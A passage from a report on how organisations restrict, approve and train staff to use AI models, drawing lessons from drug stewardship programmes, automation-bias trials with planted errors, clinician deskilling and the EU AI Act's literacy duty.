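Krikorian adds that similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. In a simulated attack run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the result makes it hard to argue that withholding one of them makes the capability unavailable. He also cites coding models that Chinese companies released openly in the week of the ban, though he concedes that this doesn't prove they match Mythos. More than 80 security leaders protested that the suspension had taken tools from defenders without removing the risk.

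According to Gold, Anthropic replies that a slower approach is needed to restrain an arms race with hackers. A delay can be useful even if the capability will eventually spread, provided defenders use the time to repair their software. Wide access also gives criminals more trusted accounts to steal, and small organisations may protect their accounts badly.

Krikorian's figures can support arguments for or against wider access to models such as Mythos. With early access to Mythos, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, which is a strong argument for giving such a model to people who can use it. Anthropic's wider effort had disclosed 1,596 weaknesses in 281 open-source projects by late May, but only 97 of them had a fix. Most of the weaknesses couldn't be used in an attack as they stood. Still, Krikorian accepts that there are too few people to sort and repair the flaws, and licensing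 the model to more users doesn't solve that shortage.

Many organisations can have access to a model while each restricts it to a few staff and a specific task. Every bank in a country could qualify for a cyber-capable model, and each could still allow only four analysts to use it, on a copy of the bank's own app. But this requires an organisation to have analysts, and developers who can fix the flaws they find. A water utility with a single IT manager might be safer hiring a security firm that already has access and can write the fixes than having its own account.

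## Unapproved use and other costs of restriction

A restriction can change what staff do without making it safer. People may get round it or switch to something it doesn't cover. Taking away a drug or a tool can hurt people who depend on it, and a rule can keep taking up time after the reason for it has gone. Researchers have studied all four problems in drug restrictions, and an organisation that restricts AI models can expect a version of each.

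### Getting round the reviewer

LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, studied a teaching hospital where doctors needed approval for certain antibiotics between 8 am and 10 pm, but not overnight. Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 pm, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. For surgical patients, 60.0% of the restricted treatments ordered between 10 and 11 pm were continued the next day, compared with 98.1% of those ordered between 9 and 10 pm. For other patients, the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%.

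LaRosa and colleagues conclude that doctors waited until the reviewers had finished for the day, and that more of the late orders were probably unnecessary. The next-day figures are weaker evidence of waiting than they look, because a reviewer had already approved the 9 pm orders and colleagues were likely to continue them whatever doctors did at 10 pm. But the figures do suggest that patients received drugs that a reviewer would have stopped. As for motive, a US government summary, *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, notes that some doctors find approval inconvenient, stressful and time-consuming.

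Reviewers also depend on what doctors tell them. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) compared approval calls with patients' records and found a clinically important inaccuracy in 39% of the calls (95% confidence interval 31% to 48%). In a second study, *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007), an expert panel judged reviewers' advice in 163 calls. The odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given wrong details, and 7.5 times as high when the errors concerned laboratory findings about bacteria. Neither study shows that doctors lied, but honest mistakes can also lead to bad decisions if reviewers never check the records themselves.

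*A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) gives clearer evidence of doctors shaping the facts they report. A teaching hospital recorded a sudden 30% rise in hospital-acquired infections, but investigators found no real outbreak. The rise had begun in the same month as a new antibiotic management programme, on the same wards. Doctors had begun recording infections more readily to justify the antibiotics they were already prescribing. The programme had therefore distorted the figures that the hospital used to detect real outbreaks.

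The same thing could happen with an intake form for AI. A personnel officer who knows that the review team won't let a model rank job applicants could ask one to "summarise each candidate's strengths", then rank the candidates from the summaries. The list of approved uses would show this as a harmless summarising task.

AI is much easier to obtain without permission than a restricted drug, because workers can get it from a supplier outside the organisation. A doctor who waits until 10 pm still gets the drug from the hospital pharmacy, so LaRosa and colleagues could count the late orders. *Stealth Stewardship* (Kim, Greenfield and colleagues, 2023) likewise used pharmacy orders to check whether doctors at a Virginia hospital system were following its approval process. But when an office worker uses a chatbot on her phone, her employer has no record of what she asked.

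*Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital* (Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi, 2026) describes a rise in night-time calls about meropenem, an antibiotic for serious resistant infections, that was wearing out the doctors who had to answer them at Texas Children's Hospital. Since November 2023, staff there may give one dose between 10 pm and 6 am without the usual approval, but must consult an infection specialist to continue. An organisation could similarly let staff use a restricted model once for an urgent job, in a system that logs the use, and have a reviewer read the log in the morning. This would be a bad rule for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file to a client.

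### Moving the problem elsewhere

In 1996 a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, restricted almost all use of cephalosporins, a large class of antibiotics, because *Klebsiella* bacteria there had become resistant to them. Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998), in *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance*, compared that year with the year before:

| Measure | Change from 1995 to 1996 |
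|---|---|
| Cephalosporin use | Down 80.1% |
| Patients with resistant *Klebsiella* | Down 44.0% |
| Use of imipenem, another antibiotic | Up 141% |
| Patients with imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*, another bacterium | Up 68.7% |

The imipenem usage figure comes from *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (Muder, 1998), a commentary on the study. Muder also quotes an editorial that compared the result to squeezing a balloon, which bulges at the other end. Doctors switched to imipenem even though it already needed approval from the hospital's infection specialists. Presumably the specialists approved it because doctors had to treat the patients with something.

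Rahal and colleagues still count the policy as a success, because other drugs worked against all but one of the resistant *Pseudomonas* samples. Muder is less sure. The study doesn't report deaths from infection or total antibiotic use, and it followed one hospital for two years without a comparison hospital. But if the hospital had counted only cephalosporin use and resistant *Klebsiella*, the policy would have looked like a complete success.

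A firm could make that mistake by blocking ChatGPT and then measuring only visits to ChatGPT. Visits would fall to almost nothing while staff moved to a less familiar chatbot, or to a summarising button in software the firm already owned. The firm should also measure how the work gets done, for example by asking staff how they now draft their reports. Like imipenem, an approved assistant may also be used for work that nobody tested it for once everything else is blocked, so the review team should expect its use to change after a ban.

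### Taking a model away

The drug evidence on withdrawing access comes from opioids. In 2016 the CDC recommended gradually reducing a patient's dose when the benefits no longer outweighed the harms. Some health systems and US states then set dose limits with few exceptions, whatever the patient's risk. In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that it had received reports of withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide among dependent patients whose doctors had stopped the drug suddenly or cut the dose quickly. It added that such patients might turn to illicit opioids such as heroin.

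In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (2021), Agnoli, Xing and colleagues followed 113,618 US patients on stable, high doses of opioids, counting a reduction of at least 15% as a taper. Healio's *Opioid tapering significantly increases risk for overdose mental health crisis* (2021) reports 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after tapering, against 5.5 without it, a ratio of 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.85). The ratio for mental health crises was 2.28. The International Association for the Study of Pain reports that faster reductions were associated with higher risk. In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (2022), a follow-up of 19,377 patients, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues found raised risks up to two years after tapering began.

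These were observational studies, and doctors may have tapered patients who were already in trouble. The overdose measure in Agnoli and colleagues' study also included emergency visits for withdrawal, which a dose cut can cause directly. Other studies disagree about who is at risk:

- *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covered 199,836 people. Overdose or suicide was slightly more common with tapering, but the study found no significant difference between stopping abruptly and staying on a stable dose.
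- *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, from British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose in people without opioid use disorder. About 70% of its patients started on doses below the minimum for Agnoli and colleagues' study.
- *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* looked at patients who had only recently begun long-term, higher-dose treatment. Those who started tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year.

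The evidence suggests that a uniform dose limit is unwise, because the same reduction may help a patient who has just started and endanger one who has taken a high dose for years. It doesn't show that tapering is always harmful, or that abrupt reductions cause all the harm.

An office can come to rely on a language model. Suppose a council's complaints team has used one to draft replies for two years and has lost three of its ten staff in that time. If the IT department switches the model off, the remaining seven will face ten people's work, and some may paste complaints into personal AI accounts to keep up. A team that had used the model for only a month could go back to its old method much more easily. This is a reason to decide early whether to keep a pilot.

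If the model is leaking residents' data, the council should still switch it off at once. Otherwise it could bring in temporary staff and then stop using the model for one type of complaint at a time. It should also ask whether anyone particularly needs the tool, such as an employee with dyslexia who relies on it to write.

### Rules that outlive their reason

Doctors use the antipsychotic clozapine to treat schizophrenia, often after other drugs have failed. According to The Medical Letter, a journal that evaluates drugs, it is generally the most effective drug for the illness and reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. In 2015 the FDA set up a national programme that required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol. Pharmacists couldn't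 dispense the drug until somebody had reported the patient's blood count.

The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025. In its safety notice of August 2025, it explained that the risk of neutropenia remains, but that the programme was no longer necessary and might keep patients from treatment. According to its *Information on Clozapine*, the FDA still recommends that doctors test patients' blood on schedule, but it no longer requires the tests to be reported before each supply. When it made the change, the FDA expected access to improve.

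The FDA's advisers had voted overwhelmingly against keeping the clozapine programme. The one dissenter, psychiatrist Walter Dunn, preferred to keep monitoring for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when the risk is greatest, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA officially removes REMS requirement for clozapine*.

AI rules can separate the check from the paperwork in the same way. Suppose a law firm made a partner countersign every AI-assisted document because early models invented court cases. If software now compares every citation with a legal database, the signature may add nothing to an internal memo, though somebody must still read the cases. Dunn's idea also transfers fairly well. The firm could check a new use closely for a few months and then check samples. Unlike clozapine, a model can change, so the firm should restart close checking when it adopts a major new version.

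Rules rarely end by themselves, because whoever abolishes one takes the blame if something goes wrong. The bank in the earlier example put a 90-day limit on its analysts' access. An organisation could also put an end date on the restriction itself, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

### How common unapproved use is

A figure for unapproved use means little without the question behind it. Take an imaginary firm with 1,000 staff, of whom 600 used AI at work last month. Of these, 250 used the approved assistant for permitted work, and 50 used it for something the firm forbids. Another 200 used personal chatbot accounts that the firm had neither approved nor banned, and 100 used tools it had banned. Honest answers would produce all of these results:

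| Survey question | Staff who answer yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Have you used a banned AI tool? | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Have you broken the firm's AI rules? | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Have you used an AI tool the firm hasn't approved? | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| The same question, put only to staff who use AI | 300 of 600 | 50% |

In practice, staff would answer less honestly, especially if they thought their manager might see their answers. Network records don't depend on staff being honest, but they miss AI use on personal phones.

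Surveys of ordinary AI use already vary for similar reasons. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. It cites an industry estimate of 46% for 2024, and a developer survey in which 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 51% of professional developers used them daily.

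Giray and colleagues also found that many organisations gave staff access to AI tools, but fewer invested in training or clear policies. Without these, staff may not know whether a particular use is allowed, and an employer that hasn't told them can't sensibly call unapproved use disobedience.

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 European workers, apparently in early 2024, about using ChatGPT in their jobs. All of them already used it at work, so the survey can't show what share of all workers do. It also didn't record whether they had a personal or a business account, which would matter a lot to an employer's security team.

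In the survey, workers whose organisations had a policy knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall, and they used it for a wider range of tasks. People who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks, especially where there was no policy. The lack of a policy may therefore discourage the most careful staff from using ChatGPT while careless staff carry on. These are associations from a single survey, though, and organisations with a policy may also train their staff better or hire people who know more.

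### Why staff do it, and what follows

Some staff use an outside tool because their organisation offers none. Others have asked for one and are still waiting. Some have an approved assistant but find that a newer model they use at home works better. An employee may also use an outside tool for privacy, because she doesn't want her manager to read that she needed help with basic grammar or asked how to word a complaint about him. She won't switch to a better approved tool if it stores every prompt under her name.

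The most obvious danger is a data leak. Nirschl and colleagues cite Australian hospitals that banned ChatGPT after medical staff entered patient data, without consent, to write clinical reports. OpenAI may use such conversations to train later models, though its business plans exclude customers' data from training by default. In 2023 a bug also exposed some users' names, chat titles and banking details to other users.

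Unapproved use also leaves an organisation without a record of what happened. If a doctor uses a personal AI account to write a discharge summary, and the summary leaves out the advice to restart a blood thinner, the hospital can't recover the prompt or find other summaries written the same way. Her colleagues may not know a model was involved. They would then look for the mistakes a tired doctor makes, and might not check a fluent summary against the full record.

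### Blocking, amnesty or a better tool

An organisation can block outside tools, offer staff an amnesty if they register what they use, or supply a good tool of its own. Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can show what happens after an organisation takes any of these steps. Nirschl and colleagues found no sign that one type of policy affected use differently from another. But a study with small groups can miss real differences, so theirs doesn't settle whether strict rules work better than guidance.

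Blocking AI tools takes effect immediately on the organisation's own computers. It makes sense where a single leak would do serious harm, and it stops staff who hadn't thought about where the data goes. It does little to stop people using the tools on their own phones. It may also push them towards a worse tool, much as restricting cephalosporins led doctors to prescribe other antibiotics.

In an amnesty, managers promise not to punish staff who report their unapproved tools by a certain date. The review team learns what people need and can approve the harmless uses first. But staff won't report again if they hear nothing for six months, or if every tool they report is banned. Under an amnesty, a hospital can agree not to discipline a nurse who pasted a patient's record into a chatbot, but it can't waive the patient's rights or any legal duty to report the breach.

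When staff use unapproved models because they lack a suitable approved one, the organisation can supply a secure, capable tool, which also lets it log their use. The tool costs money and needs regular updates, or staff will go back to better models elsewhere. The log will deter some staff from using the tool, so the organisation should say who can read it and for what purpose.

For most organisations, the sensible order is to supply a tool, hold the amnesty soon afterwards, and then block the few services that remain dangerous. Blocking first leaves people with the same work and no permitted way to get help with it. An organisation that has just discovered a serious leak may have to block at once, but it should then supply a replacement quickly.

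Whatever the organisation chooses, it can collect the missing evidence by running the same anonymous survey before the change and three months after. If it first introduces the new tool in half its offices, chosen at random, it can also separate the tool's effect from a general rise in AI use.

### When caution costs more than misuse

Some organisations probably lose more by adopting AI too slowly than by misusing it, although needless avoidance is harder to notice than a leak. Restrictions on the drug clozapine are a good precedent, because they could keep very ill patients from an effective treatment.

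How much an organisation loses by restricting an AI tool depends on whether the tool helps. Giray and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a standard task 55.8% faster. They also cite a study in which AI slowed experienced developers down, because they spent coding time on writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Suppliers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither result applies directly to current products. Most of the teams that Giray and colleagues surveyed had no objective measure of productivity or quality, so they couldn't tell which result was closer to their own.

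Not using AI isn't always a loss. Among the 20% of practitioners who didn't use generative AI, the main reasons were lack of skill or time, seeing no need for it, and finding the tools too immature. Relaxing a restriction wouldn't help those who had no need for the tools.

A rough calculation can show how much harm a restriction must prevent to be worth its cost. In a hypothetical benefits office, 20 clerks each spend three hours a week retyping scanned forms that a model could read. Over 46 working weeks that is 2,760 hours, or $69,000 at $25 an hour. If a serious data leak would cost $600,000, approving the tool saves money on average as long as it adds less than 11.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. This calculation leaves out the time spent checking the model's work, which would reduce the savings, and the harm to claimants who go without money because the model misread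 a form.

The office should compare the added risk with the risk of what the clerks do now. If several of them already photograph forms with their phones and send the photos to a chatbot, a secure approved tool could make a leak less likely, and the ban would be slowing the office's work while adding to the risk.

The office could test this by giving the tool to ten clerks, chosen at random, for three months. Someone who doesn't know which clerks used it would check a sample of forms from both groups, and the office would count all the hours worked, including time spent on corrections. With only 20 people, the test could detect only a large difference. If the ten clerks saved little time after checking the results, the restriction was doing the office almost no harm. If they processed many more forms with no more errors, and an anonymous survey showed that they had stopped using their phones,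 the office had been too cautious.

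## Training the people who use the models

Before a benefits office gives all 20 of its clerks an AI tool that reads forms, it has to teach them how to use it. Clerks need to know which forms they may put through the tool, since the office might rule out medical reports. They also need to word their requests well, for example by telling the model to mark any figure it can't read instead of guessing. They have to check the results against the form, especially the figures that decide how much a claimant gets. And they need to recognise when the tool isn't worth using, such as when a form is creased and handwritten and checking the tool's output would take longer than typing the form in themselves.

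A course can change what clerks know without changing what they do. A clerk who got full marks in a quiz on model errors may still accept a misread income figure when she is tired. Even if she starts checking every address carefully, claimants may not benefit if the errors are in the incomes. An employer therefore has to measure knowledge, behaviour and outcomes separately. Studies of AI training at work mostly measure knowledge, or how people feel about the tool, because a questionnaire costs much less than checking trainees' work.

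### Lectures in the drug programmes

The CDC lists education among the core elements of antibiotic stewardship, but warns that it is not effective on its own. Two American professional bodies, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America, concluded in their joint 2007 guideline that education without a more active measure had only a marginal effect on prescribing, and that nobody had shown the effect to last. Their 2016 guideline suggests that hospitals use lectures, leaflets and similar material to support other measures rather than on their own. The societies call this a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, so it doesn't prove that lectures fail.

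Timing is probably part of the problem, because a doctor may hear a lecture on pneumonia in March and not admit her next difficult case until May. Many poor prescriptions also have little to do with ignorance. A doctor can know that a narrower drug would probably work and still choose the broad one to be safe. The hospitals in the INSPIRE trials taught their doctors about local resistance and also showed them a recommendation on the screen as they ordered.

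Lessons about AI go out of date faster than lessons about drugs. What a doctor learns about penicillin allergy will still be true in ten years, but a supplier may fix a model's trouble with calendar dates within months and introduce a different weakness. Staff who remember the old lesson will then check the wrong things. This is a reason to teach people how to check an output, and to keep any list of a model's current faults short and marked with the date it was written.

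### What employers teach

*Between Policy and Practice* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews held in spring 2025 with 17 people who worked in or with software teams at three German organisations. None of the organisations offered training or coaching in the practical use of generative AI. One, a software company of about 150 people, had a policy requiring at least two training sessions a year on AI and the law. Some of its staff had never heard of the sessions, and others said the sessions only explained the company's AI guideline.

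That company also kept an official list of permitted tools. ChatGPT was not on it, but it was still the AI tool staff used most. Explaining the guideline had not been enough to prevent this, though the study can't show that better sessions would have done so. Several interviewees wanted clear, practical guidance, which Neumann and colleagues think matters most for less experienced users.

Some employers have no settled rules to teach. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One, who worked in a government ministry, reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing its policies.

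In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They first had to complete a one-to-two-hour online module on how language models work, how to write prompts, how to protect data and what the department's policy allowed. They then had weekly training on particular tasks, recorded tutorials and office hours. The department told staff to keep confidential data out of Copilot and to have a person review every output before use.

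*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) analyses answers from 124 of the employees, who were surveyed before the module and again in the last week. On a five-point scale, their average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62. Trust (3.20 to 3.24), ease of use and the intention to keep using Copilot barely changed. At the end, fewer people worried about accuracy and privacy, and more worried about their jobs and skills.

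Individual opinions changed more than the averages did. At the start, Shoghli and colleagues sorted the employees into 35 sceptics, 70 people who were cautiously positive and 19 enthusiasts. By the end, 40% of the sceptics had become cautiously positive and 68% of the enthusiasts had become less enthusiastic. Some of this would have happened without any training, because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give more moderate ones in the next.

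The pilot had no comparison group, and the first survey came before both the module and the software, so nobody can separate what people learned from the module from what they learned by using Copilot. The survey also measured only opinions. Employees might have worried less about accuracy because they had checked many outputs and found them sound, or because they had stopped checking. The department would have to compare a sample of documents with their sources to find out which.

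### Trained doctors and wrong advice

The best evidence on behaviour comes from medical trials in which researchers planted errors in a model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to advice without errors. For the other half, the researchers put a serious clinical error into the advice on three cases.

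In one trial, doctors offered error-free advice from an AI model averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), required that trained doctors should be able to identify the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model. Some doctors may therefore never have seen the flawed advice, and its effect on those who read it could have been larger.

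The result shows that doctors can still be susceptible to automation bias after a 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, because the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse. Half of the cases also contained an error, far more than a hospital would accept from an approved tool. Such frequent errors might have put some doctors on their guard, so the trial may understate how easily they miss a rare one.

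Qazi's group also ran a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. It randomly assigned 60 doctors trained in using LLMs to work with either their usual sources alone or those sources plus a model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, as does LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. The trial alone can't support that conclusion, because both groups had the training and differed only in access to the model.

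An indirect comparison gives the claim a little support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and suggests that benefits may be stronger when doctors are also trained to use the model. But the two studies also used different doctors and cases, and either difference could explain why their results differed. To measure the effect of training, a study would have to randomly assign which doctors receive it.

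In the companion trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. Doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told his university that these involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. In many of the other cases, the doctors must have failed to use good advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A course that teaches staff only to be suspicious could therefore make results worse, because they also have to learn to accept correct outputs.

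### Who gets misled, and when

Experience in the job gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

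| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI was right (middle column). An employer who tested staff only on such cases would not learn how they cope with its mistakes. Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the scans right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures come from an artificial test with a high error rate, so they don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic.

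Other research suggests the danger is general, though rates differ greatly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Written or visual explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. In *AI Ethics 2.0*, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a systematic review in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for flawed advice in 6% of cases. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want professional bodies to set AI competency requirements for their members.

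The order of work also seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. An employer can act on this without teaching staff much about language models. For a diagnosis, the software can ask for the doctor's own answer first. For a discharge summary, the doctor could list the three or four points that the family doctor must know, then look for them in the draft. If she had written "restart blood thinner in a week", she would have a good chance of noticing that the draft didn't mention it. But this habit takes a few minutes for each patient, and a ward that adopted the tool to save time may soon drop the habit.

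On-screen cues about a model's accuracy can also help doctors who have had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, and an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case. Each case score was the average of ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

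The case-specific score is the more interesting cue because a standing notice about AI errors gives no information about the particular case. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the effect could be very small. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong answer, which could be worse than having no light.

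Some doctors reject the idea that they should be the safeguard against a model's errors. In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, written for an American society of general internists, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) call it "a bold supposition" that physicians will catch these errors by supervising the model. They argue that developers should build tools that doctors can trust, much as a pilot trusts satellite navigation when making a flight plan. The trials support their doubts about supervision. But a hospital can't redesign a supplier's model, and someone has to check the output while its tools still leave things out. The argument is most useful when the review team decides what to approve. The team shouldn't approve a use that is safe only if tired people catch every error, even if those people are promised training.

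### Losing the skill to check

People can check a model's work only while they can still do the work themselves. Medical Economics mentions a loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

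After the software arrived, the doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a removable growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

The doctors may not have searched as hard once they were used to software doing part of the work. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the software was introduced. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one would expect the software to make up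 for it, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the workload may have affected every examination. The study gives other employers good reason to measure the same thing, but it is a poor guide to how much skill their own staff will lose.

A tool that marks growths on a video also differs from one that writes text. A doctor who corrects drafts still practises some of the judgement involved in writing them, though perhaps not the skill of noticing what is missing. Junior staff may be more at risk than the Polish specialists, because someone who has always started from a draft may never learn to write a summary from the record. Bosch and colleagues list eight things an organisation should examine before it trusts AI in software work, including how it maintains its staff's capabilities and how much authority an agent has.

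Kellogg and colleagues recommended regular work without the model for high-impact tasks. This would maintain the skill and let the employer measure it. A ward could have each doctor write two summaries a month unaided and have a colleague count the omissions. If the count rose over a year, the ward would know that the skill was declining before a system failure forced doctors to work without the model.

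### The duty in European law

Employers in the European Union also have a legal duty to promote AI literacy. Article 4 of the AI Act places this duty on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but legislators rewrote it in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| | Original Article 4 | Since 27 July 2026 |
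|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure, to its best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on its behalf | The same people |
| Required level | "Sufficient" | None that it must guarantee for each person |

The European Commission wanted to remove the duty from organisations and give the task to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The other lawmakers kept the duty in a weaker form, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The change is smaller than it may look, because the old wording already fell short of a guarantee. It asked for a sufficient level of AI literacy only "to their best extent", according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And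 Clarify Obligations*. Employers don't have to bring every individual up to a set level, but they must still take measures, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

The duty covers ordinary uses of AI. OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* reports the Commission's example of employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts. Their employer has to tell them about the specific risks, including hallucination, where a model invents things. The organisation should consider people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system and the people it affects. The duty can extend to contractors. The law does not require a particular course or certificate, and an organisation can keep its own record of training and guidance.

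National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule. They gained their powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Member states had until the same date to set up these authorities, so enforcement depends on whether a country has done so. National rules determine the penalties. The Commission says penalties should be proportionate, and that an incident linked to poor training or instructions may count against the organisation.

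Organisations that use high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, must also ensure the people overseeing those systems are competent. The high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

A small firm that uses a chatbot for translations could probably comply with Article 4 by giving staff a short briefing and a written guide. Compliance now depends on what an organisation has done, so a full attendance register may satisfy an inspector even if nobody checks the translations any better. The drug programmes' experience suggests that a briefing and a guide would have little effect on how people work, so an employer who wants to change behaviour would have to do more than the law requires.

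### Practice on planted errors

A better course would resemble the trials more than the lectures. For the ward that drafts discharge summaries, it might start with half an hour on the rules and the model's known faults. Each doctor would then receive ten old cases with names removed, each with a model-written draft. The trainer would have put errors in four of the drafts, for example by deleting the advice to restart a blood thinner, changing a dose or adding a test that never took place. Most of the errors should be omissions, since reviewers of AI-written chart summaries found far more omissions than inventions. After checking the drafts, each doctor would immediately see which errors she had missed and the passages in the record that should have alerted her.

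The six sound drafts are included to show whether a doctor rejects work that has nothing wrong with it. A doctor who rejected all ten drafts would catch every planted error but would be no use as a checker. The trainer should therefore record both the share of planted errors each doctor caught and the share of sound drafts she wrongly rejected.

One session gives little evidence of how well an individual doctor catches errors. A doctor who catches 70% of errors has about a 24% chance of catching all four in one session (0.7⁴), but only about a 1.4% chance of catching all 12 over three sessions. The ward could hold the sessions every few months and after any major change of model, which would also keep the examples current.

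Medical teachers have begun to build exercises of this type. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that followed a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. The full design for a working ward goes beyond what anyone has shown to work:

| Part of the design | What supports it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
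| Practice on planted errors | Planted errors misled trained doctors, so they reveal a real weakness | Whether practice helps people catch errors in real work |
| Forming a view before reading the output | Clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first | Whether busy staff keep to the habit |
| A warning tied to the particular case | A gain of 7.6 points among 72 trained doctors | Tasks other than diagnosis, and each cue by itself |
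| Repeated sessions | Education alone had no proven lasting effect on prescribing | How often to repeat them |
| Feedback on the user's own work | Trials in drug programmes | Whether it improves the use of language models |
| Regular work without the model | The fall in detection at the Polish clinics | Whether it prevents or reverses the loss |

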